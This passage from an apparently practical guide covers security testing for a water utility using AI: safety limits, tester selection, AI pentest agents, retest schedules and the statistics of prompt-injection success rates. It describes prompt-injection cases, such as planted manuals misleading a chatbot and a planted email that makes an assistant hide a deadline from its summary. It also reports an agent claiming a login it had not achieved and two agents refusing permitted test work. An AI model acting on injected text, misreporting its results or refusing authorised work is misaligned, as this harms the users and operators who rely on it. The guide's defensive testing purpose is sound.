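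The agencies give firmer advice on design. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They want a person involved before AI actively controls equipment, and they warn that problems can grow before operators notice them. They advise owners to set thresholds for returning the plant to ordinary automation or manual control, and to plan how to bypass an AI system that fails.

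All of this is voluntary. The agencies note that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, so an owner who wants a contract to require a combined test will have to write much of the specification.

### Do safety systems limit the harm?

In a well-designed plant, an attacker who fools the model, or even controls it completely, may be able to do only modest damage if other safeguards hold. The reservoir could have a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water gets too high, regardless of commands from the model, the PLC or the operator. Large plants often have a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors and controllers, that shuts down the process before it becomes dangerous. The PLC can also block set points outside a fixed range, and an operator can reject bad advice.

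*SiLR* (2026) reports a test in which every action an agent proposed had to pass a fixed check before it took effect. The 60 attacks included messages that impersonated an operator and demanded an extreme set point. None succeeded, though with so few attempts the true success rate could be as high as 6%.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) studied faults rather than attacks. They gave an AI agent supervisory control of a simulated chemical plant with 11 independent safety functions that it could not bypass. Without the agent, the plant stopped 18 times in 20 fault scenarios, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With three of the four language models, agents whose actions had to pass a check reduced the stops to between five and eight. With the fourth and smallest model, the plant stopped 13 times when nothing checked the agent's actions, 15 times when another language model did, and seven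 times when fixed rules did.

That experiment also shows that safety functions don't protect against an attacker who wants to stop the plant, because they prevent a dangerous state by stopping it. Similarly, the float switch prevents an overflow but not a shortage. If an attacker makes a nearly empty reservoir look full, the model will recommend no pumping and the town may run out of water.

Fixed ranges have a different weakness. They stop extreme values but not plausible ones. Every command in the tank attack that Abbas and colleagues devised was within the permitted limits. In the jet-engine experiment, a fixed range could not detect an attack that made a failing engine look healthy. Arunkumar and colleagues put the cost of a missed failure at $50,000 and that of an unnecessary repair at $200.

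Human approval is probably the weakest of these limits. The operator at the water utility approved the pumping because the screen showed the same false level that had misled the model. In Lee and colleagues' larger experiment, attacks that tried to exploit the approval step succeeded in 37.5% of sessions with GPT and 49.2% with Claude. The approver in that experiment was a simple program, so a person might do better, though perhaps not a tired operator who has accepted good advice for months.

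The argument is still mostly right about the worst physical damage, if the protection does not depend on data or equipment the attacker can reach. That has to be checked in each plant. According to the description of the coating-machine agent, nobody has tested its safety layer against deliberate attempts to break it. Other owners may not have done such tests either, without disclosing it.

### What a combined test would check

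A combined test can start with the pump and work back towards the model. Most of it is best run on a test set-up with copies of the historian and the model, a spare PLC and a simulated reservoir.

| Limit | What the testers try | The limit fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Float switch | During an outage, an engineer runs the pump and lifts the float by hand | The pump keeps running |
| Range of set points in the PLC | Values just outside the range, then a series of permitted values chosen to cause harm | The PLC accepts a forbidden value or the simulated reservoir overflows |
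| Operator's approval | False recommendations mixed with ordinary ones on a training screen | An operator accepts one that would cause a loss |
| Return to manual control | Someone switches off the model without warning during an exercise | The operators cannot keep the level safe |

To test the PLC limits, the testers can replace the model with a short program that sends the most harmful recommendations they can think of, so they don't need to fool the model. This follows the Microsoft red team's advice about worst-case output. If the PLC and the float switch stop these recommendations, the result will still hold after the supplier replaces the model.

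Testers need to make more attempts against an agent that can change settings, because its limits are more complicated. The software in *Narrow and Deep* checks whether the agent may change the setting, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently changed something. It also limits the size of each change, the total change per hour and the time between changes. Testers should try to break each rule separately, then combine permitted changes. They should also look for any other way to write to the PLC, since an attacker could use it to bypass all of these rules.

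Next, the testers attack the model by putting false readings into the copied historian. They should use only the access that the OT test showed an intruder could get. They should also know how the alarms work, because the fixed attacks in the jet-engine experiment made weak defences look strong. Some of the false readings should change slowly over several weeks, since gradual drift can shift the history that a check relies on. Delayed messages are also worth trying, since Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi weakened some industrial intrusion detectors by changing only the timing of network traffic (*Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, 2026). The testers should judge success by the level in the simulated reservoir, because a small error in the model may do more harm than a large one.

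The test should include enough false recommendations to estimate how often operators would accept one. If they reject all of 20 false recommendations, they might still accept up to about 14% of such recommendations in the long run (at 95% confidence). They should know that an exercise is taking place, but not which recommendations are false. Some of the false recommendations should come with matching false readings on the screen, and the operators should be able to check a second source, for example by reading a pressure gauge or phoning someone at the reservoir.

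The utility can begin before it hires anyone who understands AI. At the next planned outage, an engineer can test the float switch and trace its wiring to check whether it works without the PLC. If it does, the testers can spend less time on overflows and more on the risk of the reservoir running empty, which the switch doesn't prevent.

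## Choosing testers, automation and frequency

An engineer can test the float switch, but the water utility will need outside help with most of the other tests. The testers it already hires for its office network may never have worked with a PLC or attacked a language model, and they may not say so when they bid.

| Test | Skills beyond ordinary penetration testing | A question to ask before hiring |
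|---|---|---|
| Industrial equipment | Industrial protocols, device hardware, testing without stopping the process | How did you check that your tools were safe for the last controller you tested? |
| AI systems | Prompt injection, document indexes, agents, judging results that vary | If an injected instruction fails, how many times do you try it again? |
| AI that affects a plant | Both of the above, and knowledge of what the process can tolerate | Who will decide whether a wrong recommendation is dangerous? |

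SANS Institute's *ICS613*, a brochure for a five-day course, gives a good idea of what an office tester must learn before testing a plant. Students first take single devices apart on a bench. They then learn to plan a test with plant staff, to attack a simulated plant from a compromised computer using mostly the tools already installed there, and to assess a network passively. Finally, they start from a physical consequence and work back to an attack that would cause it, which office testers rarely have to do. Five days is too short to learn a process such as water treatment, so the plant's own engineers still have to take part in the test.

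A single team with all these skills can follow an attack from the office through the historian to the model without stopping at a contract boundary. Separate specialists usually know their own part better, but they leave the connections between parts untested, as the two testers did when they stopped on either side of the plant firewall. A small utility probably can't find or afford a permanent mixed team. It can hire specialists separately if it puts one person in charge of a single scope and has each tester start where the last one stopped.

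### Supply and certificates

*Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), a survey for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts 1,141 software security providers in the UK and 111 AI security providers, up from 66 a year earlier. The AI security providers are firms rather than individual testers, and some sell monitoring or advice. They mentioned penetration testing more than any other service, but the smaller firms typically offered only one or two AI services, and many firms used their own methods because the field has no agreed one.

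The shortage may partly reflect low demand. When asked what would lead them to offer more, 71% of AI security providers chose much higher demand and 51% chose legislation. None of those with gaps in their services blamed the cost. If clients leave AI out of scope because few firms test it, and firms don't train testers because few clients ask for AI testing, a few large buyers could change this fairly quickly.

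OT testers are harder to count. SANS Institute (2025) called its course the first of its kind and claimed that most organisations lack the expertise to assess their own plants safely. SANS has a commercial interest in that claim, but the late date of the course suggests that formal training has been scarce. NIST gave a similar reason for dropping independent testers from its OT baseline.

In a Cobalt survey of 150 security leaders, 37% said they would consider changing provider to get AI testing expertise, and 23% complained that testers lacked the specialised knowledge modern systems need, according to SecurityBrief UK's *AI security drives demand for faster pentesting models* (2026). Cobalt has a commercial interest in these findings because it competes for such customers.

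Certificates are less useful for choosing testers than their names suggest. GIAC's *Global Industrial Cyber Security Professional* describes a three-hour exam with 82 questions, for an audience that includes analysts, engineers, managers and vendors. The certificate covers industrial security broadly and does not prove that somebody can attack a PLC safely. GIAC also recommends its GRID certificate to industrial penetration testers, among others, but it covers monitoring, forensics, incident response and malware analysis. In a 2025 course list, SANS Institute matched three of its industrial courses with certificates but showed none for the penetration testing course.

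The training company OffSec has a more practical exam for AI. After its *AI-300* course, which takes 50 to 100 hours and covers language models, groups of agents and document search, candidates spend 24 hours attacking AI systems to earn a certificate. The certificate is evidence of skill with those systems, but not with a model that processes pump pressure data.

In July 2026 CREST, a membership body that accredits security firms, began accrediting them for "AI-enabled" penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms. Buyers could easily misread this accreditation, which covers the responsible use of AI in penetration tests, not the testing of AI systems. CREST planned a separate accreditation for testing AI systems, according to Simpson (2026). A utility that wants its chatbot tested should ask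 which of the two a firm holds.

No certificate is enough to show that a tester is qualified, so the client should ask for a redacted report of a similar test. The client should also ask for the names of the people who will do the work, because the firm may assign someone other than its best OT tester.

### Ten professionals and several AI agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a large university's live computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. All had a student account and the same kind of attack computer, and each professional received $2,000 for about ten hours of work.

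The researchers also built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others. The agent tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. They ran two versions and counted only results from the first ten hours.

| Tester | Findings reported | Valid | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each professional | 3 to 13 | 97% for the group | About $60, from the average US salary |
| ARTEMIS with several companies' models | 11 | 9 (82%) | $59 |
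| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 (55%) | $18 |
| Codex and two versions of CyAgent | 5 to 7 | 4 each | Not given |

Three other agents found nothing. Two refused the task and one got stuck while exploring the network.

The version of ARTEMIS with several models came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded difficult and severe findings. It cost about as much as employing a professional. The price of $18 an hour that Lin and colleagues also stress was for the other version, which came seventh. Neither price includes the researcher who watched each agent the whole time, or the member of the university's IT staff who watched the network. An agent may still save clients money, because a testing firm charges them more than its testers' wages.

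The agents made errors that people rarely make. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a device with a default password because the server returned "200 OK". The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone using a browser would have seen. Eight of the ten professionals found a flaw in a device for controlling a Windows computer through a web page, but ARTEMIS had trouble with it. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server-management device that none of the professionals managed to break into. The professionals gave up because modern browsers refused to open the device's page, while ARTEMIS used a command-line tool that could still access it.

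### How much one test can miss

The ten professionals made 69 valid reports of 49 different vulnerabilities. On average, each found about seven, or 14% of the group's total. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. Two testers had 13 valid findings each, the most of anyone, and judging by the titles of their reports, they had none in common. One of the two had the highest score in the study, but that tester's list does not include the Windows flaw that eight others reported.

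A client who hired any one of them would have received a largely accurate report with no sign of how much was missing. The true total is higher than 49, because ARTEMIS found flaws that no professional reported.

The gap would probably be smaller in an ordinary test, because most tests last one or two weeks and the professionals were still reporting new flaws near the end of their ten hours. Many of the 49 flaws were minor, and every professional found at least one critical flaw. One tester was therefore enough to show that an intruder could take over something important, but not nearly enough to find every way of doing it. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked, so it may have been easier than a real attack.

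If a client can pay for ten days of testing, two people working separately for five days each may find more problems than one person working for ten days. Lin and colleagues did not test this, but the low overlap between testers' findings makes it worth trying. Changing testers from year to year has a similar effect, and the main drawback is that a new tester needs time to learn the network.

The agents' results are already out of date because ARTEMIS ran on older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of passwords, sessions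 and routes between the stages of an attack. A review that large inevitably covers many older models, so the weakness may be smaller now. The differences between the human testers are the more lasting result because they don't depend on any model.

### What testing firms let AI do

In November 2026, CREST published a study of 26 firms that carry out threat-led penetration tests. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of the firms used AI beyond experiments. They used it most for reporting and assessment, then for reconnaissance and preparation. In the same study, 65% expected AI to support at least 40% of their tasks over the following year.

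Far fewer providers let AI carry out tests autonomously. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question did, but one commercial provider did. The headline of 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI 最新調查* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, wrongly applies this restriction to every provider.

These numbers are small, as the 81% is only 21 firms. If the 11 regulated providers were a random sample, the true share allowing autonomous tests could still be as high as 24% (at 95% confidence). The study focused on financial services, where a test on live banking systems can do a lot of damage and regulators take an interest. Firms that test web shops may well be less strict. The study contains little evidence about industrial testing, though plant operators have at least as much reason for caution as banks.

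In the same survey, 92% of the firms said testers need the client's explicit approval to send client information to an outside AI service, but only 62% said the same about autonomous testing actions. A utility should require both approvals in its contract. A diagram showing which office computers can reach the pumps would help an attacker, and the tester's AI service may keep a copy. 商傳媒 adds that 92% of the firms consider checking AI output a core skill for the next year, and 88% expect to need more testers with AI expertise. So automation, at least for now, is increasing the demand for skilled people.

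### Does automation widen coverage?

In *The next evolution of the penetration test must include agentic AI*, Kaplan argues that AI should test broadly and quickly while people work on creative attacks and business logic. He runs Synack, a testing company that sells this combination. He cites unnamed research in which organisations tested only 32% of their attack surface. If that figure is right, automation could help a great deal, since a script can work through thousands of addresses that a person would skip.

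The university test provides some support for this. ARTEMIS found that outsiders could change the settings of a room-monitoring system and a smart-lighting hub, which none of the professionals reported. These findings widened coverage towards building equipment. But ARTEMIS rated both flaws as more serious than the researchers did. It also worked from a list of address ranges that people had written, so it would not have found a PLC on a serial cable, however fast it worked.

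Lin and colleagues also gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them with at least one level of hint, so it could carry out the attacks but hadn't recognised where to try them. When told only which machine to examine, it found one of the four and often reported minor flaws instead. An agent testing a plant without knowing the process would probably do the same, reporting old software versions but not that a tank could overflow.

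Buyers seem to have become more sceptical of tools that work alone. Muncaster (2026), in *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*, reports a 20-point fall in the share of organisations relying solely on AI automation. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*, reports that over three-quarters of respondents said their AI scanners had missed critical flaws. The figures come from Cobalt, which sells tests led by people. Human testers also miss critical flaws, as the ten professionals showed.

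Automation is most useful for testing language models, where a tester may need many attempts to find an attack that rarely works. A script can make those attempts overnight, which widens coverage because few people would make that many by hand, but someone must first decide what counts as a failure. Without that decision, or if the scope is unchanged, automation mostly repeats the familiar part of the test more often.

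### Before an automated tester goes near a plant

Automated OT testing can be far from a test of a plant, as ICSSPulse, the platform for practising attacks on simulated equipment, shows. It scans for devices, reads and writes values over two industrial protocols, and uses a language model to write the report. Takaronis and colleagues tried it on simulated Modbus devices, a simulated water treatment process and a model production line. The platform does not cover reprogramming a controller, attacking engineering workstations, overloading a device or attacks in several stages. It also leaves the tester to judge which weaknesses matter, so a polished report may contain little analysis of the danger.

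Its method of finding Modbus devices would be a poor choice on a live network. For each possible device number, it can try four types of data at several addresses. Covering all 247 numbers could take more than 4,000 requests, many for addresses that don't exist, and an old PLC may never have received a request like that.

Agents have already moved equipment in a laboratory, so the worry is not that they are incapable. At the university, the researchers could stop an agent by ending its program, shutting down its computer or cutting its connection. All three are sensible, but they work only after somebody notices a problem, and a single message can be enough to start a robot arm or freeze a controller. Besides the usual precautions for a live test, such as a trial on an identical spare, a plant therefore needs limits that act before the message arrives:

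1. A firewall outside the agent's control blocks every address that is not in scope and limits the rate of traffic.
2. A filter that understands the protocol blocks every command that would write a value or change a program.

Somebody other than the plant's operator should also be ready to cut the agent's connection, and a separate computer should record everything the agent sends.

Instructions in the agent's prompt can't replace the firewall and the filter. An agent reads text from the machines it attacks, so an intruder could use prompt injection against it by leaving a hostile instruction in a file or a device name. If the plant can't provide both safeguards, the agent should work only on a replica or on records exported from the plant.

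### A yearly test or a test after each change

A yearly test is easy to budget for and remember, but systems change between tests, and results from an old AI model are a poor guide to its replacement. If a supplier replaces a chatbot's model every three months, a yearly test covers the model in use for at most three months of the year.

The alternative is to test whenever something important changes. The table gives rough estimates of the work for the water utility in a busy year. The numbers are invented, but a client can replace them with its own.

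| Change | What to test again | Days each time | Times a year | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Recorded attacks, some new ones, and ordinary questions for comparison | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| New prompt | Recorded attacks, run by a script | 0.25 | 6 | 1.5 |
| New tool or permission | The worst action the tool allows, then attempts to trigger it by injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New controller program | Set-point limits and alarm timing, on a spare PLC | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
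| New remote connection | What a contractor's test account can reach | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

That makes 10.5 days of retests, about the same as a ten-day yearly test. At eight hours a day and the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for an employed tester, the yearly test would cost $4,800 and the retests $5,040. At the $200 an hour their professionals received, they would cost $16,000 and $16,800. Retests may cost more in practice because an outside firm has to plan and report on each small job, so it makes sense to train the utility's own staff to do the simplest ones. Prices for AI work also vary widely. In the survey for DSIT, 37% of AI security services cost a client at least £50,000 a year, while 35% cost nothing.

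Testing only after changes depends on somebody noticing them, and a supplier may update a model without announcing it. Attackers also improve while the utility's own systems stay the same. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. A yearly test with new attacks catches some of what retests after changes miss, so the utility needs both. It can shorten the yearly test because the retests will already have covered much of the chatbot and the remote connections.

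Frequent testing helps only if the organisation fixes what the tests find. Cobalt, which sells continuous testing, found that organisations with continuous programmes were 4.5 times more likely to fix critical findings within three days than those that tested for compliance or at irregular times, according to SecurityBrief UK. Continuous testing may not be the cause, because organisations that are good at repairs may be more likely to choose it. The same report found that only 52% of all findings were fixed within five years. A utility with many unfixed flaws should spend its next few testing days on repairs.

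A workable calendar for the utility would be:

- **Every week:** a script repeats recorded attacks and ordinary questions on the chatbot. A sudden difference in the answers may reveal an unannounced update.
- **Every month:** someone compares the lists of remote connections, AI tools and controller programs with last month's, and orders any retest that is due.
- **Before a change goes live:** the testers do the work in the table. After an emergency change, they do it within a week.
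- **At each planned outage:** engineers test the float switch, the limits in the PLCs and the restart.
- **Once a year:** testers attack the office network, the web applications, the chatbot and the routes into the plant, using new methods and preferably new people.
- **Every second year:** somebody from outside the plant leads the OT test.
- **After an incident:** the testers try the attacker's route again once the repairs are finished. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* gives regulators a similar option for financial firms.

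The utility should agree in advance which changes trigger a retest, because a project manager with a deadline will be tempted to call every change minor. After a spelling correction in the prompt, running the test script is enough, but giving the AI system permission to close work orders requires a human tester, even if the supplier describes the change as a small improvement.

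## Reading the report and judging coverage

Suppose the water utility has received four reports, on an office test, a boundary test, a bench test of a spare PLC and a test of the staff chatbot. All four summaries contain the words "no serious findings". Before taking that as reassurance, the manager reading them needs to know what each group of testers tried and where they stopped.

### What a clean result shows

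A clean report on an office network shows that one team did not get in with the time and methods it had. That offers some reassurance, because many attackers also give up after a while. But when Lin and colleagues tested ten professionals, each found on average only about 14% of the flaws the group found together, so a second team might well have got in.

The bench test shows that one spare PLC withstood certain attacks. The 40 PLCs in the plant may run older software or have different settings, so an engineer should compare each one with the spare. If 31 match, the result applies to those 31, and the other nine remain untested. Differences can also produce false alarms. If the plant's PLCs require a password and the spare does not, an attack that works on the spare may fail in the plant.

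"No path found" in a boundary test can mean that the firewall blocked the testers, that they ran out of time, or that they reached an agreed stopping point. If they reached the historian and stopped because the rules forbade a connection to a PLC, the last step is untested and the path may be open. The testers should therefore record the furthest point they reached on each route and why they stopped there.

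A chatbot may resist an attack ten times and give way on the eleventh, so its clean result depends on the number of attempts.

### How many attempts are enough?

Let p be the chance that a planted instruction works each time the chatbot reads it, and suppose that no attempt affects the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

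If an attack works 2% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. With 200 attempts, the chance is about 98%.

The client who reads the report has the reverse problem. The client knows that n attempts failed, and wants to know how high p could still be. The usual answer is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

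(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. It is about 26% after ten failures and about 1% after 300. When the number of failures, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 2% attack work | Upper bound if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 50 | 64% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 98% | 1.5% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1.0% |

The 26% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of how often the attack works. The true rate could be zero, but ten attempts are too few to distinguish zero from 20%. Even 1% may be too high for a chatbot that many people use. If staff questions cause it to read a planted manual 100 times, an attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once.

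### When the formulas fail

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Suppose that an injection always works when someone asks about one pump and never works otherwise, and that 2% of questions concern that pump. A tester who picks one question at random and repeats it 200 times has a 2% chance of seeing the attack work, rather than 98%. If all 200 attempts fail, they count as one observation, for which the upper bound is 95%.

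Varied attempts can add up quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition, held that spring, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. About 3% succeeded. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings. With ten, most models did so in nearly all of them. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give an 89% chance of at least one success, so the formula is roughly right here. But these attacks had already worked on at least one model, and the models are now old.

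Some later results fit the formula much less well. The table uses figures from VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6 and from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The other two rows come from system cards, the documents in which a developer publishes a model's test results. Anthropic gave the GPT-5.6 Sol figures in July 2026 and the Claude Opus 5 figures in September.

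| Model | Success on one attempt | At least one success | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 attempts | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 attempts | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 attempts | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 attempts | 6% |

The tests differed, so the table is not a ranking of the models. In every row, repeated attempts achieved less than the formula predicts, probably because nearly all attempts fail on some tasks, while a few attempts are enough on others.

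Another test in the September card shows this clustering directly. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran an automated attacker called Shade 200 times in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that chance, at least one would have succeeded in practically all 40 scenarios, but this happened in only 27. A tester who used only the other 13 would have seen all 2,600 attempts fail and, using the formula, put the success rate below about 0.1%.

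Clients should therefore ask for the number of different scenarios as well as the number of attempts. In a browser test, ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios all failed against Claude Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.3%. If the ten attempts in a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 110 independent observations, and the bound would be 2.7%. The second figure is safer to use, though it applies only to scenarios like those tested. Attacks on Opus 4.6 often succeeded when it controlled a screen, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat.

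Neither bound holds if the attacker improves. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 scenarios. Its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93%, and it succeeded at least once in every scenario. Filters that check incoming text for injected instructions reduced the rate to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

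Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios used to judge it. Real attackers usually don't know the target so well, and many attempts may give them away. This is a fair point about strangers, but a contractor who uses the utility's chatbot every week could also practise on it.

A second competition suggests that even a long test may end before attackers run out of ideas. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, and the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. Participants knew which action they had to trigger and could see the conversation beforehand, which made the task easier than most real attacks. But they had only one turn, so they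 could not build up an attack gradually.

Fixed sets of attacks also lose value as developers improve their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company's latest models already scored too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal much more. OpenAI therefore trained a stronger automated attacker. A client should ask when the testers last added new attacks.

### What the testers must write down

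Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the minimum evidence for a finding about an AI system. A clean result needs much the same record, because without it nobody can tell which attacks the testers tried. The table adapts their list, adds exclusions and untested paths, and is filled in for an invented test of the utility's chatbot.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A contractor can upload manuals but has no staff login |
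| Failure criteria | The chatbot gives a wrong maintenance interval or marks an uninspected pump as inspected |
| Versions and settings | Model version, standing instructions, filters, document collection and tool permissions on the test date |
| Trials | 12 planted documents with 25 attempts each; 3 successes, all from one document |
| Effect and repair | A planner could skip an inspection; a person should confirm every interval |
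| Exclusions | No attempts to overload the provider's servers |
| Untested paths | Tampering with the model at the provider |

The trials entry needs a breakdown by document. Three successes in 300 attempts is 1%, but all three came from one document, which succeeded in 12% of its attempts.

The threat model should include how the attacker's text reaches the AI system. In the 2025 competition, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat, so testers who only typed into the chat would have missed the more successful route.

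Recording the version accurately can be difficult. In the first Shade test of Claude Fable 5.1, a safety filter redirected many requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which supplied 95% of the valid responses. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. A report that listed only "Fable 5.1" would therefore have attributed the successful attacks to the wrong model. Gray Swan also found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used the models' reasoning step because the default setting had changed.

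Testers must record what an agent did as well as what it told the user. Most attacks in the 2026 competition counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a planted email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. A tester who read only the summary could easily have reported no problem.

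For a test of industrial equipment, the listed versions should include those of the PLC's software and its control program. The testers should also list every command they were not allowed to send, because a safety restriction such as sending no write commands also limits what the test can show.

### Twelve ways to cause three losses

The utility's conventional test covered 93% of its assets. The table instead lists 12 attack paths to three of the losses the utility most wants to prevent. A path counts as examined only if the test could have shown whether the attack would work.

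| Loss | Attack path | Conventional test? | Test to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overflows or district loses pressure | 1. From an office computer through the plant firewall to a PLC | No | Boundary and bench |
| | 2. From a contractor's remote login to a PLC | No | Boundary and bench |
| | 3. From the internet through a mobile modem to a PLC | No | Boundary and bench |
| | 4. False readings mislead the pump model and the operator | No | Combined AI and plant |
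| | 5. A supplier's altered update changes the PLCs' software | No | None available |
| Staff skip maintenance on a failing pump | 6. A stolen office login lets an intruder change work orders | Yes | |
| | 7. A planted manual misleads the chatbot | No | Chatbot |
| | 8. Someone tampers with the chatbot's model at the provider | No | None available |
| Customers' data leaks | 9. A flaw in a web application exposes records | Yes | |
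| | 10. An intruder on an office computer reaches the customer database | Yes | |
| | 11. A reused staff password opens a web application's administration page | Yes | |
| | 12. The chatbot reveals records that the user may not open | No | Chatbot |

The conventional test examined four of the 12 paths, or 33%, and none of the five that affect the water supply.

A boundary test that includes every way into the plant and a bench test of one spare PLC would together cover the first three paths, bringing the total to seven (58%). The utility should buy these two tests first, because they concern the worst loss and can be done without attacking a running pump. Testing the chatbot would add two more paths, making nine (75%). The combined test of the pump model would bring the total to ten (83%), but it needs a simulated reservoir and people who understand both the model and the plant.

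These tests would cover at most three more of the utility's listed assets: the historian, the pump model and the chatbot. The share of machines covered would rise only from 93% to 94%, while the share of attack paths examined would rise from 33% to 83%.

The path figure has weaknesses too, because it depends on how the paths are listed. The table leaves out an infected engineering laptop, and adding it as a thirteenth path would lower the figure from 33% to 31%. Adding theft of customers' payments instead, with two paths that the conventional test examined, would raise the figure to six out of 14, or 43%. A manager could also split path 9 of the original 12 into ten kinds of web flaw, all of them tested, and report 13 out of 21, or 62%, without any new testing. The utility should therefore agree on the list before the tests and show the board the whole list, not just a percentage.

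"Examined" also overstates the coverage of a path that one tester tried for an afternoon. The board should see the number of days or attempts beside each path.

### Was a penetration test ever meant to measure coverage?

Many testers would say that a penetration test doesn't need to cover every attack path. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe the value of conventional testing as evidence that an attacker can, under stated assumptions, use a weakness to cause a real consequence. A tester who finds one such path has supplied that evidence, even if 11 other paths remain untested. On this view, having skilled testers work through a list of paths could leave them less time for the unexpected findings that make the test worth buying.

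This is right about a single test, but the utility has to judge a whole programme. Its board uses the reports to decide where to spend money, and will form an opinion about coverage even if nobody calculates it. The security manager can keep the list of paths and leave the testers free to choose their methods. Some testing days should also have no assigned path, so testers can look for routes that nobody listed.

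AI red teaming has a different tradition. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that existing practice suggests its main aim is a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface", an aim practitioners often call coverage. They add that the field lacks a coherent theory. They also discuss the criticism that developers' own teams fall short of this aim, partly because they favour the developers' categories of harm over those that users might describe. A client who buys both kinds of test shouldn't assume that both teams tried to be comprehensive.

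### What to do where testing is impossible

The utility cannot test two of the paths itself. It has no right to attack the chatbot provider's systems, and it can't reproduce every way someone might tamper with a supplier's update. The tests of the first three paths are also incomplete, because the testers never send a hostile command to a live PLC. The utility can reduce all of these risks through design review, monitoring and exercises.

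| Untested part | What the design review must settle | What monitoring must catch | What the exercise must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered PLC update | Whether the float switch works regardless of the PLC's software | Software or a control program that differs from the approved copy | Staff can run the pumps by hand and restore the approved software |
| Tampering with the chatbot's model | Whether a wrong answer can cancel an inspection without a person checking the manual | Changed answers to questions with known answers | Staff can find and recheck work orders that relied on the chatbot |
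| A hostile command to a live PLC | Which computers can send commands, and which values the PLC rejects | A command from an unexpected computer | Operators notice a false set point and respond in time |

The utility can ask suppliers for evidence of their tests, with the same details it expects from its own testers. If a supplier sends only a certificate, the utility still doesn't know whether the path was tested.

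Monitoring helps only if it leaves enough time to respond before the damage is done. In the example tank that Abbas and colleagues describe, staff would have less than four seconds to respond after the alarm, so a message to a security team would arrive far too late. Monitoring is more useful against a false maintenance interval, which may take weeks to ruin a pump.

Someone should test the monitoring as well. An engineer can connect the spare PLC to the monitoring system, change a harmless line in its program and see whether anyone calls. If nobody does, the utility should not rely on the same alert for the other 40.

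The board should see these measures in a separate column, for example "ten paths tested, two reviewed and monitored". Reporting the combined total as 100% coverage would hide the difference between an attack that failed and one that nobody tried.

### How many findings do organisations fix?

An attack path stays open until somebody fixes the flaws testers found. Most repair figures come from Cobalt, so they describe its customers better than organisations in general.

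Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), based on Cobalt's tests, gives a median of 67 days to resolve a finding, about five times the two-week target that most organisations set themselves. Organisations had become much faster at fixing serious findings since 2017, but the share of findings they fixed had barely changed in years.

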